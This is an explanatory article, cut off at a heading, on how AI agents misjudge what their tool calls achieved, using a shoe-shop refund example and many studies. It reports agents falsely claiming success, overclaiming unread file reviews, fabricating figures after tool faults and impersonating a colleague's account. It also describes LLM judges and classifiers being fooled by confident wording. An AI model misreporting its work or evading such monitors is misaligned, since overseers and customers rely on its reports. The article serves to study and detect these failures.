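# Checking what AI agents believe they did against outcomes that arrive late

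## What an agent believes it did, what it did, and what came of it

An AI agent is a computer system in which a language model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out. Unlike a chatbot, which only writes text, an agent can also send an email, change a row in a database or move money. The model writes a request, the software passes it to an outside service, and a reply comes back as text for the model to read. Most of an agent's information about what it did comes from these replies.

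This works as long as the replies are right and stay right. Some are wrong when they arrive, and others become wrong weeks after the agent closed the case, for example when a bank returns the money or a customer disputes the purchase. Anyone checking an agent's account of its work has to compare it with evidence that may come late, from people the agent never dealt with.

Engineers call an outside service of this kind a tool, and one request to it a tool call. The Model Context Protocol (2025), a common standard for connecting models to tools, gives a weather lookup as its example. The request names the tool and one argument, the location New York. The reply contains a line of text (72°F, partly cloudy) and a field called isError, set to false. That field is often the only indication of success or failure that a program can read without interpreting prose. The debugger LLDB, which implements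 the protocol, treats a missing field as success. Mehan (2026), in *Can MCP Clients Decide What to Do After Failure?*, provoked 21 failures on ten live servers. In three, the text described a failure but the machine-readable part did not mark one.

An agent's record is the history its software keeps of the task, the model's requests, the replies and the reasoning in between. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues, 2026) compares this record with the world, meaning the database rows, files and stored values that the agent's actions produced, and points out that nothing guarantees that the two match. In one of the paper's two test beds, an agent looks up values and enters them in a grid, such as the meals in a weekly plan. The agent declared itself done in 1,074 of 1,350 runs. In 393 of those, the grid held a wrong value that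 a receipt (a message stating that an action was received or carried out) had confirmed as set. The receipts were accurate, because they confirmed only that the value had been entered, not that it was the right one. In the other test bed, a set of simulated everyday apps, all 72 successful writes took effect in the database, so the gap between record and world varies a good deal with the setting.

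An agent's "belief" here means only what its record and reports contain and what the agent then acts on. This definition applies whether or not a language model has beliefs in a richer sense.

### An $80 refund

Suppose a shop runs an agent that handles returns. A customer sends back a pair of shoes, and the agent requests an $80 refund through the shop's payment service. The service responds with "success". The agent tells the customer that the money is on the card and closes the case.

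An action's response, effect and outcome are easy to confuse. The *response* is what the tool returned to the agent, here the word "success". The *effect* is the change the action made in the world, whatever the tool returned. The *outcome* is the eventual result of that change, including any later reversal or dispute.

The response to the agent's refund request confirms less than the agent tells the customer. At the payment company Stripe, the status "Refunded" means that Stripe has initiated the refund, but according to Stripe's *Understanding refund statuses*, it "doesn't guarantee that the refund has landed on the customer's side". For refunds where Stripe must first ask the customer for bank details, *Refund and cancel payments* lists the status "succeeded" beside the event that the money "is expected to arrive". Both statuses are accurate, but an agent that reads "succeeded" as "the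 customer has the money" is making an assumption that the status doesn't confirm.

The payment service should show a refund and $80 less in the shop's balance, and the shop's own ledger should have an entry for the refund, though it may not. *FinalityBench* (Sharma, 2026), a test of how agents handle unsettled payments, models a single order as four systems record it: the payment processor, the ledger, the firm's order-tracking software, and the bank feed. Each system receives its own stream of messages about events, and those messages can arrive late, twice or never. The four can therefore contradict one another for minutes at a time even when each correctly processes what it has received. If the processor has made the refund but the ledger has not posted it, the books are wrong even though the refund is real.

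According to Stripe, the customer sees the credit about five to ten business days after the refund, depending on the bank. If the shop refunded very soon after the purchase, the original charge may drop off the statement instead, and the customer will not find an $80 credit. The refund can also fail, for example because the account has closed. The bank then sends the money back, Stripe returns it to the shop's balance, and the status changes to "failed". This can take up to 30 days, so the agent's record may have contained "refunded $80" for a month while the customer received nothing.

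Suppose none of this goes wrong and the $80 refund arrives on day seven. In week six, the same customer disputes the original purchase with the bank that issued the card. If the bank takes the payment back from the shop, which is called a chargeback, the shop has paid out $80 twice for one pair of shoes. Stripe warns of this double payment where customers pay by bank debit. According to Stripe's *Pending refunds due to insufficient or negative account balance*, a dispute can also replace a refund that is still pending because the shop's account lacks funds, and the refund then fails. Whether the shop recovers its second $80 depends on the dispute procedure. The agent finished its part six weeks ago, and its record still reads "success".

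### The formal version

Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, write a tool call as a tuple (a, r, S, S′). Here a is the action the agent sends off, r is the response it gets back, S is the true state of the world before the action and S′ the true state after it. They call a tool *atomic* if and only if

r ≡ (S → S′),

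that is, if the response faithfully reports the change from S to S′. With an atomic tool the action either visibly succeeds or visibly fails.

In the refund example, S might be the state where the shop's balance is $5,000 and the purchase stands, and S′ the state where the balance is $4,920 and a refund exists. An atomic refund tool returns "success" when S′ includes these changes and "failure" when S′ is the same as S. If the connection drops after the money has moved, the agent gets an error even though S′ differs from S, so the tool is not atomic. Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues distinguish a response channel from an effect channel. Over an ordinary network the two are separate, so one can fail while the other works.

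They describe their definition as consistent with atomicity in databases, where a transaction either commits completely or rolls back and exposes no partial effects. The two ideas seem less similar to us than that suggests. Database atomicity is about the change itself, while the definition for tools is about whether the reply matches the change, which is what matters for what an agent ends up believing. A refund can go through completely, which satisfies database atomicity, and the reply can still get lost on the way back.

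The tuple also has only one "after" state, while a refund has several. S₁ is the world a second after the call, S₇ is the world on the day the credit arrives, and S₄₂ is the world on the day of the dispute. A perfectly atomic tool reports only the change from S to S₁. So even where engineers can make a tool atomic, the agent gets a true belief about the call's effect but still doesn't know the outcome.

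In HTTP, the protocol that carries most web traffic, a server can return status code 202, "Accepted", to indicate that it has taken on work but not finished it. According to the standard's text, which parlov reproduces, such a request "might or might not eventually be acted upon", and HTTP has no way to send a second status code when the work ends. An agent that receives a 202 therefore knows only that the server has accepted the request, and it has to check later for the outcome unless someone has built another channel to report it.

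### Old facts badly reported, and new facts

An agent's belief about its action can turn out wrong because of a faulty report of an existing fact, or because of a fact that did not exist when the agent acted. Sharma gives the example of a chargeback that follows a correct decision, calling it "a new fact about the world, not a mis-delivered old one".

The construction of Sharma's benchmark shows that this distinction is more than verbal. A hidden log holds the true events of each order, and six kinds of fault disrupt the messages from the log to the four systems. A late chargeback cannot be a fault of this kind, because adding one changes the log and therefore the task. An earlier version of the benchmark listed late chargebacks as a seventh kind of message fault, but that fault never occurred in 1,605 episodes.

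In one of Sharma's cases, an agent can't tell from a status page whether a payment is still pending or has settled without the page being updated. A shop submits a card payment at second 10. The payment settles at second 300, but the message that should update the processor's status page is lost. An agent that checks the page at second 121 reads "submitted", which is correct because the payment has no result yet. An agent that checks at second 400 also reads "submitted", although the payment settled 100 seconds earlier. The second agent could get the result by querying a better source, but the first can only wait.

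In the shoe shop, the ledger entry was already missing on the first day but was badly reported, while the dispute in week six was a new event. The refund that bounced on day twenty is harder to classify because it depends on what the agent wrote. If it wrote "we have sent your refund", that was true, and the bounce is new information. If it wrote "the money is on your card", the response didn't support that claim, even if the bank had later accepted the payment.

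Agents arguably should not be excused entirely for failing to anticipate new facts. No one can foresee a particular dispute, but a shop that handles thousands of refunds can estimate what share of them will end in disputes, and an agent could be expected to act on that estimate. Sharma's scoring instead compares each agent with a reference that is given the timing and outcome of the pending payment but no information about later chargebacks, so the reference ships some orders that anyone who knew of those chargebacks would hold back. That seems right for judging a single decision, but it would be a poor way to judge a policy, whose cost depends partly on the rate of late disputes.

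### Mistaken reports and unsupported reports

We now consider only the moment when the agent reports, in the case where the $80 never left the shop's account. *Feedback* means everything the tools had returned to the agent by then.

| The refund did not happen | Agent reports "refunded" | Agent reports "failed" or "not confirmed" |
|---|---|---|
| **Feedback: success** | Mistaken report: false, though the feedback supported it | Justified doubt, if the agent has checked elsewhere |
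| **Feedback: failure, pending, or nothing usable** | Unsupported report: false, and the feedback gave no warrant for it | Honest failure |

Both entries in the "refunded" column are cases of *false success*, a claim that a task is complete when the state of the system shows it is not. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, gives the example of an airline agent that announces a $686 refund that does not appear in the database. Advani sorted 1,730 failed customer-service runs by their closing messages and found 616 false successes, 753 honest failures and 361 ambiguous cases. The test compares the agent's claim with the final state, so the count alone does not show in how many of the 616 runs the agent had been misled.

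*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) compares an agent's final message with its transcript to check whether the agent did the work it reports. Twelve models reviewed sets of files, and in 67.9% of runs the agent did not open every file. In 52.8% of those incomplete reviews, the agent explicitly claimed that the review was complete. No tool had misled these agents. The test does not measure the quality of the work, so an agent that claims to have read a file it skipped is overclaiming even if it happens to miss nothing, while an agent that passes on a tool's false "success" in good faith is not.

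Unsupported reports can be blatant. *HINTBench* (2026), a benchmark of risky agent behavior, has a label for them, and its examples include an agent that reports uploading five files after the tool returned three successes and two failures. Perhaps more often, an agent reports a step as finished when it is still under way. In *Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026), an agent in a simulated bank had to settle a truck loan and get the bank's lien on the title released. In one attempt, the agent told the customer that the lien "is being released". In another, it wrote that the lien "has been released", while its own request still asked a colleague to sign and send the paperwork. Over eight attempts each, GPT-6.1 Sol met the requirement on the title's status every time, Gemini 4 Argon and Grok 4.7 five times, and Claude Opus 5.5 four times.

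Sometimes the feedback an agent gets is true but covers only part of the job. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that merged its changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the code and reported "Done". It had pushed to a branch in the main repository, but the pull request it was meant to update followed a branch in the contributor's own copy. The tests checked the code, not whether the changes had reached the pull request.

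Mistaken reports are caused by faults upstream. For example, *A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers* (2026) describes a bug in which the server sends a success response even though the underlying tool has failed.

It is sometimes unclear whether a tool misled the model or the model made an unsupported report, because a tool's response can contradict itself. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026), a model looked up values such as an account balance through a tool that never returned a usable one. Under the standard prompt, the model never misreported when the response carried an error status. When the status read "ok" and the value was blacked out, it misreported in 45.3% of cases, mostly by asserting a balance anyway. The status was misleading, but the contents gave the model no balance to report. We would call these reports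 unsupported because the number had no usable source, but the experiment suggests that whoever maintains the tool could prevent most of them by returning an accurate error code.

When an agent tells a customer something false, the right repair depends on whether its report was mistaken or unsupported. If the report was mistaken, overseers should fix the tool or have the agent check the account before it writes to the customer. Penalizing the agent would punish it for trusting a service it had every reason to trust. If the report was unsupported, a better tool may change nothing. Overseers can't distinguish the two cases from the claim and the state of the database alone, so they also need the tool's response exactly as the agent received it. Even that won't show why an agent went beyond its evidence. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026), a study of agents acting in physical settings, found models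 that reported success after making no progress, but could not determine from their behavior whether they had misjudged the situation or were using the report as a default way to stop.

Dates matter for a similar reason. If the shop records the week-six dispute as a false report, the agent's error rate rises for something it could not have got right, but if the shop leaves the dispute out, nobody learns that some refunds cost $160. To separate false reports from later outcomes, the shop has to store both when each later event happened and when it heard about it.

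## How agents come to hold false beliefs about their own actions

Many of an agent's false beliefs about its actions start when a tool returns something wrong or incomplete, though agents also make unsupported reports when their tools work. Engineers can learn which faults agents catch by deliberately producing faulty tool replies in tests.

### Faults in what the tools return

The shoe shop's agent could receive at least six kinds of faulty reply.

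| Fault | What happens | What the agent may wrongly conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout after dispatch | The payment service makes the $80 refund, but the connection drops before the reply arrives | The refund failed |
| Delayed visibility | The refund exists, but the page the agent checks does not list it yet | There is no refund |
| Partial success | The agent asks for three refunds in one request, and the service makes two | All three customers have refunds |
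| Stale conflict | The service rejects a second request because the order has changed since the agent read it, and the change was the agent's own first refund | Someone else changed the order, and the refund still has to go out |
| Truncated data | A search for the week's returns shows the first 20 of 60 | There were 20 returns |
| Misleading output | The service returns "success" for an order number that does not exist | The customer has the refund |

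After a timeout, a delay or a stale conflict, an agent may believe that an action failed when it worked. If it retries, it may pay the customer twice, for a total of $160, so engineers often have agents check the account first. Partial success, truncated data and misleading output are more likely to make an agent believe it finished something it did not.

Careful reading does little to help an agent notice that a tool has truncated its results. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026) describes a database with 4,772 matching documents and a search tool that returns at most 20. The output begins "Found 20 document(s)", so the agent reviews 20 documents and moves on. A second model that compares the agent's answer with the tool's output will approve the answer, because the other 4,752 documents appear in neither. Better labels don't always prevent mistakes either. In the paper's experiments, agents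 kept using document numbers as scan numbers even when the labels named the numbering system.

An agent can be partly responsible for the misleading output it gets from a tool. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that made up a placeholder argument, such as the file path "path_to_local_copy", and passed it to a tool that reported success when it should have rejected the input.

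A reply can also be true for only a moment. *Incident-Arena* (2026), a set of repair tasks for agents, includes a stress test in which an outside process breaks a database again about once a second, so no repair can last. In 11 of 17 runs, the agent reported that the fault was resolved. Each of those agents had checked its work with a test write that happened to succeed between two breakages, so the check covered less than a second. On the normal version of the task, all 17 runs ended with a lasting repair and a correct report.

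### Why partial data does more harm than an error message

A timeout or a conflict produces an error, but truncated data looks like any other reply. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) bases an experiment on this difference. The agent sees an error message when a call times out, a tool is missing or an argument is rejected, but it has to infer from the content that data is corrupt.

In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) gave agents 30 tasks that each needed two to seven tool calls on real files, databases and a local web server. In each test run, one chosen call hit one of nine faults. Timeouts, network errors and locked databases cleared up on half of the retries, while the other six faults persisted through every retry. Every task had another route to the answer. Four models (Llama 3.1 in two sizes, DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5) made 2,100 runs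 with a fault, and a judge compared each final answer with the known truth.

| Fault | Fabricated | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truncated or altered data | 38.3% | 22.2% | 39.5% |
| Malformed output | 16.4% | 28.1% | 55.6% |
| Permission denied | 15.3% | 78.1% | 6.6% |
| Timeout | 14.7% | 25.3% | 60.0% |
| Network error | 13.9% | 27.8% | 58.3% |
| Login required | 13.2% | 53.4% | 33.3% |
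| Command ends with an error | 11.1% | 33.3% | 55.6% |
| Not found | 11.1% | 30.3% | 58.6% |
| Database locked | 6.1% | 38.6% | 55.3% |
| **All faults** | **17.3%** | **37.1%** | **45.6%** |

"Fabricated" here means that the agent stated a wrong or unsupported answer as fact, regardless of intent. The fault in the top row, which Kaynar and colleagues call "partial success", is a reply with missing or altered data, not an action that half worked. In one of their examples, a read returned only half of the rows. The agent added them up correctly and reported total revenue of $32,000 when the right answer was $48,750, which counts as fabricating.

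The 38.3% probably underestimates the effect of damaged data. The fault fired in 307 runs, but in 84 of those it changed nothing, for instance because the reply already had only one row.

Agents fabricated less often after repeated failed attempts, the opposite of what we would expect if they invented answers out of desperation. Agents that repeated a visibly failing call three or more times fabricated in 7.0% of cases and mostly reported failure honestly. Among those that repeated it at most once, 20.7% fabricated. Some of this gap follows from how the faults work, since truncated data gives the agent no visible failure to repeat. But agents also rarely repeated a call that returned damaged data. In 554 of 609 such runs they repeated it at most once, and 27.8% of those 554 runs ended in fabrication. Kaynar and colleagues use the term "silent ingestion" for this pattern, in which the agent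 accepts bad data when it first receives it and builds on it.

A follow-up experiment gives stronger evidence for this explanation because it changed only the content of the reply. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs after a misleading partial result, about 20% after an empty result, and 16.0% after an explicit denial. The effect varied by model. DeepSeek-V4's fabrication rate fell from 25% to 0%, while the smaller Llama model's fell only from 37% to 33%, so that model was inventing answers almost regardless of the reply.

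Kaynar and colleagues conclude that the type of fault matters more than the model in determining how often agents fabricate. By their measure, fault type accounts for 6.1% of the variation in fabrication and the model for 3.8%. That difference is fairly small, and the models still varied a great deal. DeepSeek-V4 fabricated in 5.5% of all faulted runs, and the smaller Llama in 25.9%. Claude Haiku 4.5 recovered almost as often as DeepSeek-V4 but fabricated in 19.0%, so a model that is good at solving the task can still be dishonest when it fails.

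The remedies tested worked best when the agent had received an error message. A short instruction never to invent values cut fabrication from 17.3% to 13.7% overall, but did not reduce it for truncated data (38% before, 40% after), because an agent can't follow the instruction if it hasn't noticed that anything is missing. Having a stronger model check the agent's figures against the tool outputs cut the rate to 10.8% overall, but only to 32.1% for truncated data, because the wrong total matched the rows the agent had received. Removing the step in which the model reasons before acting raised fabrication to 25.6% overall and 52% for truncated data.

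*AgentCheck* (2026), a workbench for testing agents, shows a similar split. Five agent setups passed about nine in ten tests when a tool failed to run properly, but about five in ten when the tool returned poor data. A Llama agent was again the exception, passing only three of ten tests for one of the faults that kept a tool from running properly.

These experiments mostly concern what an agent reads, rather than actions such as issuing a refund. Kaynar and colleagues graded final answers, not changes to the world. The result applies to actions to the extent that agents learn what they did by reading. An agent that looks up its own refunds and gets only half the list is in the same position as the one that summed half the revenue.

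### When bad feedback is worse than none

*Don't Blindly Trust It* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an unreliable tool is better than no tool by running the same agent under three conditions. The agent's searches returned real results, misleading results, or no evidence, in which case it had to answer from the model's existing knowledge. The instructions, available actions and eight-step limit stayed the same.

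On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one Wikipedia page, the small model Qwen2.5-7B scored 44.8 out of 100 with real results, 22.3 with none, and 4.7 with paragraphs from the wrong pages. (The score measures word overlap with the correct answer.) GPT-4o, an older but much stronger model, scored 65.8, 52.7 and 2.8 in the same three conditions. Wrong results also hurt more than missing ones in arithmetic. Qwen solved 83% of a set of math problems with a working calculator, 52% with no usable output, and 14% with a calculator whose results were off by about a tenth.

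The damage depended on the bad results continuing. When only the first search misled the agent, Qwen scored 39.1, well above its score with no evidence. *When Tool Outputs Go Wrong* also supports this. It took successful runs, replaced one important tool output with a wrong one, and let the agent continue with tools that worked correctly. Across 3,175 runs, 87.5% of those judged still reached the right answer, mostly without the agent mentioning that anything had been wrong. This figure may overstate how well agents recover, since they had already solved all of these problems once.

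Persistent bad feedback is worse than none when the agent could have done reasonably well without feedback. Llama-3.1-8B scored only 2.9 on HotpotQA with no evidence, so its score had little room to fall when misleading evidence lowered it to 0.1.

False belief explains only part of the loss. When given misleading results, GPT-4o used an average of 7.8 of its eight steps, so it seems to have kept searching when it could have answered half the questions from memory. On FEVER, which tests whether an agent can tell if evidence supports a claim, Qwen's accuracy fell from 67.1% with no evidence to 11.0% with misleading evidence. That is worse than picking a label at random, so many runs probably ended without a usable answer.

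Zhang and colleagues added a check that accepted a result only if repeated queries agreed. At a high level of corruption, it rejected nearly all the bad results for Qwen and let none through, but scores improved only a little because the agent then had to rely on its own limited knowledge. An agent reporting on its own actions has no such knowledge to fall back on without feedback, since no model learns in training whether a particular refund went through. But it can usefully tell a customer that the refund is "not confirmed", an answer that would earn no points on a quiz. Filtering out unreliable replies could therefore improve an agent's reports more than it improved Qwen's answers.

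However, querying the same tool again is a weak check. The faulty calculator returned the same wrong number each time the agent repeated a calculation, and a payment service with a buggy status page would presumably keep returning the same wrong status.

### Evidence that agents have and do not use

Agents often have the information they need to correct their errors. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs, mostly by teams of agents answering research questions. In 68 of them (72%), evidence contradicting the error appeared before the run failed. The agents acted on it in only seven. In 41 runs, an agent had the evidence in its input and never mentioned it. In another 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence but carried on. For example, one agent noted that its distances to some gyms were "simulated" and then reported the gyms as verified.

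The errors typically entered about a fifth of the way through a run and surfaced much later. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent, which was logged into the company chat as an administrator, renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and waited. For the remaining 81 turns it reported that it was still waiting for a reply, because it believed Alex had received the message. It had seen evidence to the contrary twice but never went back to it.

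An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 29 of the 95 runs, and agents responded to problems in 34, usually by retrying or making a new plan. None of these responses fully removed the error. When agents made a new plan, they typically changed the next action but kept the belief that had caused the problem, so they soon ran into the same problem again.

The sample contains only failures, so these figures are not the rate at which agents ignore evidence. An agent that noticed the contradiction and corrected itself would often have succeeded, and its run would not be in the sample. The figures are therefore compatible with the high recovery rate in *When Tool Outputs Go Wrong*, which started from successes. A language model annotated the runs, and Wang and colleagues report no human check of its consistency. None of the runs had consequences outside its test environment, so they cannot show whether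 agents are more attentive when money is involved.

In 25 of 58 runs of one system, the model provider's content filter stopped the lead agent, and the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. Anyone who read only the agent's record would have found that answer there and credited it to the model. This finding does not depend on the annotation.

### How often agents report success falsely

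Advani's 1,730 failed customer-service runs come from 9,876 runs on tau2-bench, a simulation in which agents from eight model families change flights, process returns and fix phone problems. When a run ends, a program compares the database with the state the task called for. Advani searched the closing messages of the failed runs for phrases that claim completion, such as "successfully", and for phrases that admit failure, such as "I cannot". A person who labeled 200 of the messages agreed with the automatic labels 91.5% of the time.

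| Setting | Runs | Failures | False success, share of failures | False success, share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | about 10% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | about 10% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 0.4% |
| **All** | **9,876** | **1,730** | **36%** | **6%** |

Advani reports that agents falsely claimed success in 45–48% of failed airline and retail runs. This does not mean that nearly half of their success messages were false. Across all runs, 616 of 9,876, or about 6%, ended in a false success. An overseer can use the share of all runs to estimate how many customers got a false message, and the share of failures to estimate how many failures will go unnoticed if the agent's own report is the only check.

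The telecom rate may be low because the simulated customer in those tasks can check the state of the phone independently, which may make it harder for an agent to declare a problem solved. Advani treats this as a hypothesis, since telecom is the only setting where the customer can check and it also differs from the others in other ways.

The rate also varied widely between models, from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. The Qwen model reasons at length before it answers, but in the runs Advani inspected, it used that reasoning to argue that its action should have worked, without checking whether it had.

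The second dataset gives a much higher rate of false success, but it deserves less weight. In AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps, an agent writes "success" or "fail" to a database when it finishes. In 1,425 (75.8%) of the 1,879 failed runs with such an entry, the agent had written "success". The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 and DeepSeekCoder, all several generations old. The count also leaves out 3,120 runs in which the agent wrote no status, and two agent designs that always wrote "success" on finishing. The data confirm that false success also occurs outside chat, but they are a poor guide to how often current agents report it.

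Smyth and colleagues found that newer models still claim to have completed file reviews that they did not finish. Some of the incomplete reviews falsely claimed that the agent had read everything, and another 27.5% did not mention the gap, so four in five were misleading. Grok-4.6 made an explicit false claim in only 9.8% of its incomplete reviews but did not mention the gap in 65.9%. A monitor that checked only for false statements would rate it as one of the most honest models in the test.

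Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of the defects the researchers had planted in the files, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted an incomplete review missed even more, 76.8%, but their readers knew to look again.

The rates probably overstate what happens on ordinary tasks. Smyth and colleagues made the sets of files large because smaller ones did not reliably produce the behavior, and they developed the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus. They suggest the behavior may come from training that rewards a convincing report whether or not the agent did the work. OpenAI gave a similar explanation for false claims by its o3 model, and responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding admissions of failure. The GPT-5.6 models, which came later, still claimed a full review in 48.4% of their incomplete runs.

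Everyday use looks less alarming, at least for the worst cases. A language-model judge reviewed 8,600 real coding sessions and flagged severe overselling in about 2%. Overselling counted as severe if the agent's conduct was blatant or its claim had serious consequences, such as untested code going live. The 2% therefore excludes milder exaggeration.

Agents may also report differently on damage than on success. In *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026), agents harmed a database in 739 trials and wrote a report in 616 of them. In at least 26 of those reports (4.2%), the agent missed or denied the damage. More often, the agent wrote no report. This happened in 123 trials, nearly always because the agent ran out of turns. Counting only false statements would miss these trials.

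When agents report falsely on their work, they mostly overstate what they achieved. Of the false claims collected in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, 235 (69.3%) did so, and the largest group of these, 110 claims, presented unfinished work as complete. In *AgentSWE* (2026), where coding agents build other agents, nine reports contradicted the record, and all nine claimed completion. None of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure contradicted it. This evidence suggests that an overseer can trust reports of failure more than reports of success. That may not hold for payments, where a timeout after a successful refund leads an agent to report a failure that never happened.

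A run can also fail without any sign of trouble in the individual steps. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, present ThinkingBox, a test environment from Microsoft and several universities with 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking or approving access to an application. Each task has a list of checks on the final state of the databases and, for some tasks, on the agent's closing message. The verdict is their product,

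V = c₁ × c₂ × … × cₘ,

where each check c is 1 if the run passes it and 0 if it does not. One missing change, or one extra change to the wrong customer's account, makes the whole product zero.

Claude Opus 5, the best of 18 models, passed 66.5% of attempts and solved 47.5% of the tasks on all 20 attempts. If it had the same 66.5% chance of passing every task, it would solve only about 0.03% of them 20 times in a row (0.665²⁰). So the model must be dependable on nearly half of the tasks and much less dependable on the rest. Qwen3.8-27B solved 89.4% of the tasks at least once in 20 attempts but only 10.9% every time. A shop that tries an agent once on each kind of refund would learn little about which kinds the agent can handle dependably.

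Many of the failed attempts ended without errors, after valid calls that changed the database. A monitor that watched for error messages would have missed them. Li and colleagues did not count how many of these agents claimed success, so their failure rate does not measure how often agents falsely claimed it.

### Why judges missed false success, and what simple classifiers caught

Overseers often have a second language model read an agent's transcript and decide whether the agent finished the task. Advani tested five such judges on tau2-bench with several prompts and measured AUROC, the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1. The best combination of judge and prompt scored 0.640, using Claude Sonnet 4.5 without the agent's closing message. The same judge scored 0.632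 when given the task's full requirements, which the agent had not seen.

The judges seem to have responded to tone. Three of them rated runs that ended in confident language as 0.27 to 0.36 points more complete, on a scale from 0 to 1, than runs that ended in an admission of failure, regardless of what had happened. False and real successes both contain confident language, so it doesn't help a judge tell them apart.

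Advani also reports that judges failed on AppWorld, with a best score of 0.54, but the result is weak evidence of that. The sample contained only failed runs. The agent falsely claimed success in half of them and admitted failure in the other half. The judges had to say whether the agent had completed its task, and the correct answer was always "no", so a perfect judge would have given every run the same rating and scored 0.5.

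The tau2-bench result is more solid, but its judges (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini) are now old. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) tests newer monitors, including Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.3, on finding and disclosing what an agent had decided during a long task. They still missed between 22% and 75% of the cases on the two larger test sets. The monitor had the relevant evidence in view but misjudged it in 69% to 81% of those misses, and in every miss on a smaller set, so better access to the transcript would not have prevented most of these errors.

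Language models judge agent runs much better when they have the truth to compare with. Kaynar and colleagues had two models sort the same runs in two ways. The models agreed on 67% of runs when naming the type of failure from the agent's behavior, and on 94% when comparing the final answer with the known correct one. Smyth and colleagues also rely on a judge, but they first compute from the tool calls which files the agent never opened, so the judge only has to compare that list with the agent's message.

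Advani got better results than the judges with a much simpler program. It counts the words and pairs of words in a run, gives more weight to those that are rare in other runs, and learns from labeled examples which ones go with false success. On tasks it had not seen in training, it reached an AUROC of about 0.83, and a neural network with 184 million parameters did no better. The program runs in about a millisecond, compared with four seconds for a judge, so a team could apply it to every conversation.

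The paper's most striking comparison is less reliable. Advani reports that if people review the 10% of runs that look most suspicious, the classifier finds 72% of the false successes and the best judge finds 13%. But the two figures appear to come from different mixes of runs. The share of false successes in a sample equals precision (the fraction of flagged runs that are false successes) times the share of runs flagged, divided by recall (the fraction of all false successes that are flagged). This gives about 7% for the classifier (0.50 × 0.10 / 0.72) and about 45% for the judge (0.58 × 0.10 / 0.13). If 45% of runs are false successes, even a perfect judge that flags 10% of runs can find no more than 22% of the false successes. The classifier is still clearly better, as the AUROC scores show, but not by the factor of four to eight that the paper gives.

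Such a classifier transfers well to new models, but less well to new lines of business or newer runs. When trained on seven model families and tested on the eighth, it averaged about 0.91. When trained on airline tasks and tested on retail tasks, or the reverse, it scored at most 0.69, because it had learned vocabulary specific to one trade. With 50 to 100 labeled examples of each kind from the new setting, the score rose to 0.79–0.83. A classifier trained on runs from 2024 scored at most 0.73 on newer ones. A shoe shop therefore probably could not use an airline's classifier, but it could train its own fairly cheaply if it had a reliable way to find out which refunds had happened. It would also have to relabel examples as its agents and products changed.

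Even then, half of the runs flagged at the 10% level are false alarms. The program also processes only text, so if two refund conversations read the same and only one refund reached the account, it cannot tell them apart. It is also fairly easy to fool. When Advani rewrote honest admissions of failure in a confident style, the verdict flipped in roughly 20–25% of cases, for both the classifiers and the judges.

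## Checking effects and waiting until an outcome is final

When two refund conversations read alike but only one refund went through, a query to the payment account shows which one. Before a shop can automate that query, someone has to write a *postcondition*, a testable description of what must be true in the world if the action worked. For the shoe refund, the postcondition might be that the account contains exactly one refund for this order, for $80.

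Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues write a postcondition as a function C(S′) that equals 1 if the state S′ after the action contains every expected effect, and 0 otherwise. For an agent that records invoices, their postcondition is

C(S′) = [the row exists] ∧ [its invoice number is the one requested] ∧ [its amount is the one requested],

where ∧ means "and". A check that looked only for the row would miss a half-finished write, such as a row with no amount.

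Software can't derive a postcondition from the request alone, so an engineer has to write one for each kind of action and can easily leave something out. In the paper's other test task, the agent has to create a customer record, activate it and send exactly one welcome message. The postcondition printed for that task checks only the status and the activation date, so it would still be met if the customer got the message twice.

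### True, false and unknown

A *verifier* is a program that tests a postcondition. It only reads state, so running it repeatedly does no harm. Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues let it return true, false, or, if the state is inconclusive, unknown.

"Unknown" is necessary because many services take a while to show a change. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested agents on six simulated services, including a mail service whose search results run 120 seconds behind. If a verifier searches ten seconds after the agent sends a message and finds nothing, the message may or may not have gone out. Finding nothing after three minutes is much better evidence that it wasn't sent. Both empty results look the same, so the verifier has to know the service's lag and the time of the request to choose between "false" and "unknown".

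Agents often treat lagging search results as current. Li studied cases where a write had worked, its reply got lost, and the agent checked before acting again. The agents still duplicated the write in 13.4% of these cases on services with lagging reads, compared with 0.8% on services with current reads. Across a wider set of faults, strong models duplicated 28% to 31% of the writes they could look up, but only 13% of those they could not. When they had no way to check, they usually asked a human operator, who always knew the answer in this simulation. A real operator might not, but the result suggests that an unreliable check can do harm by replacing a more cautious response.

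### Idempotency keys

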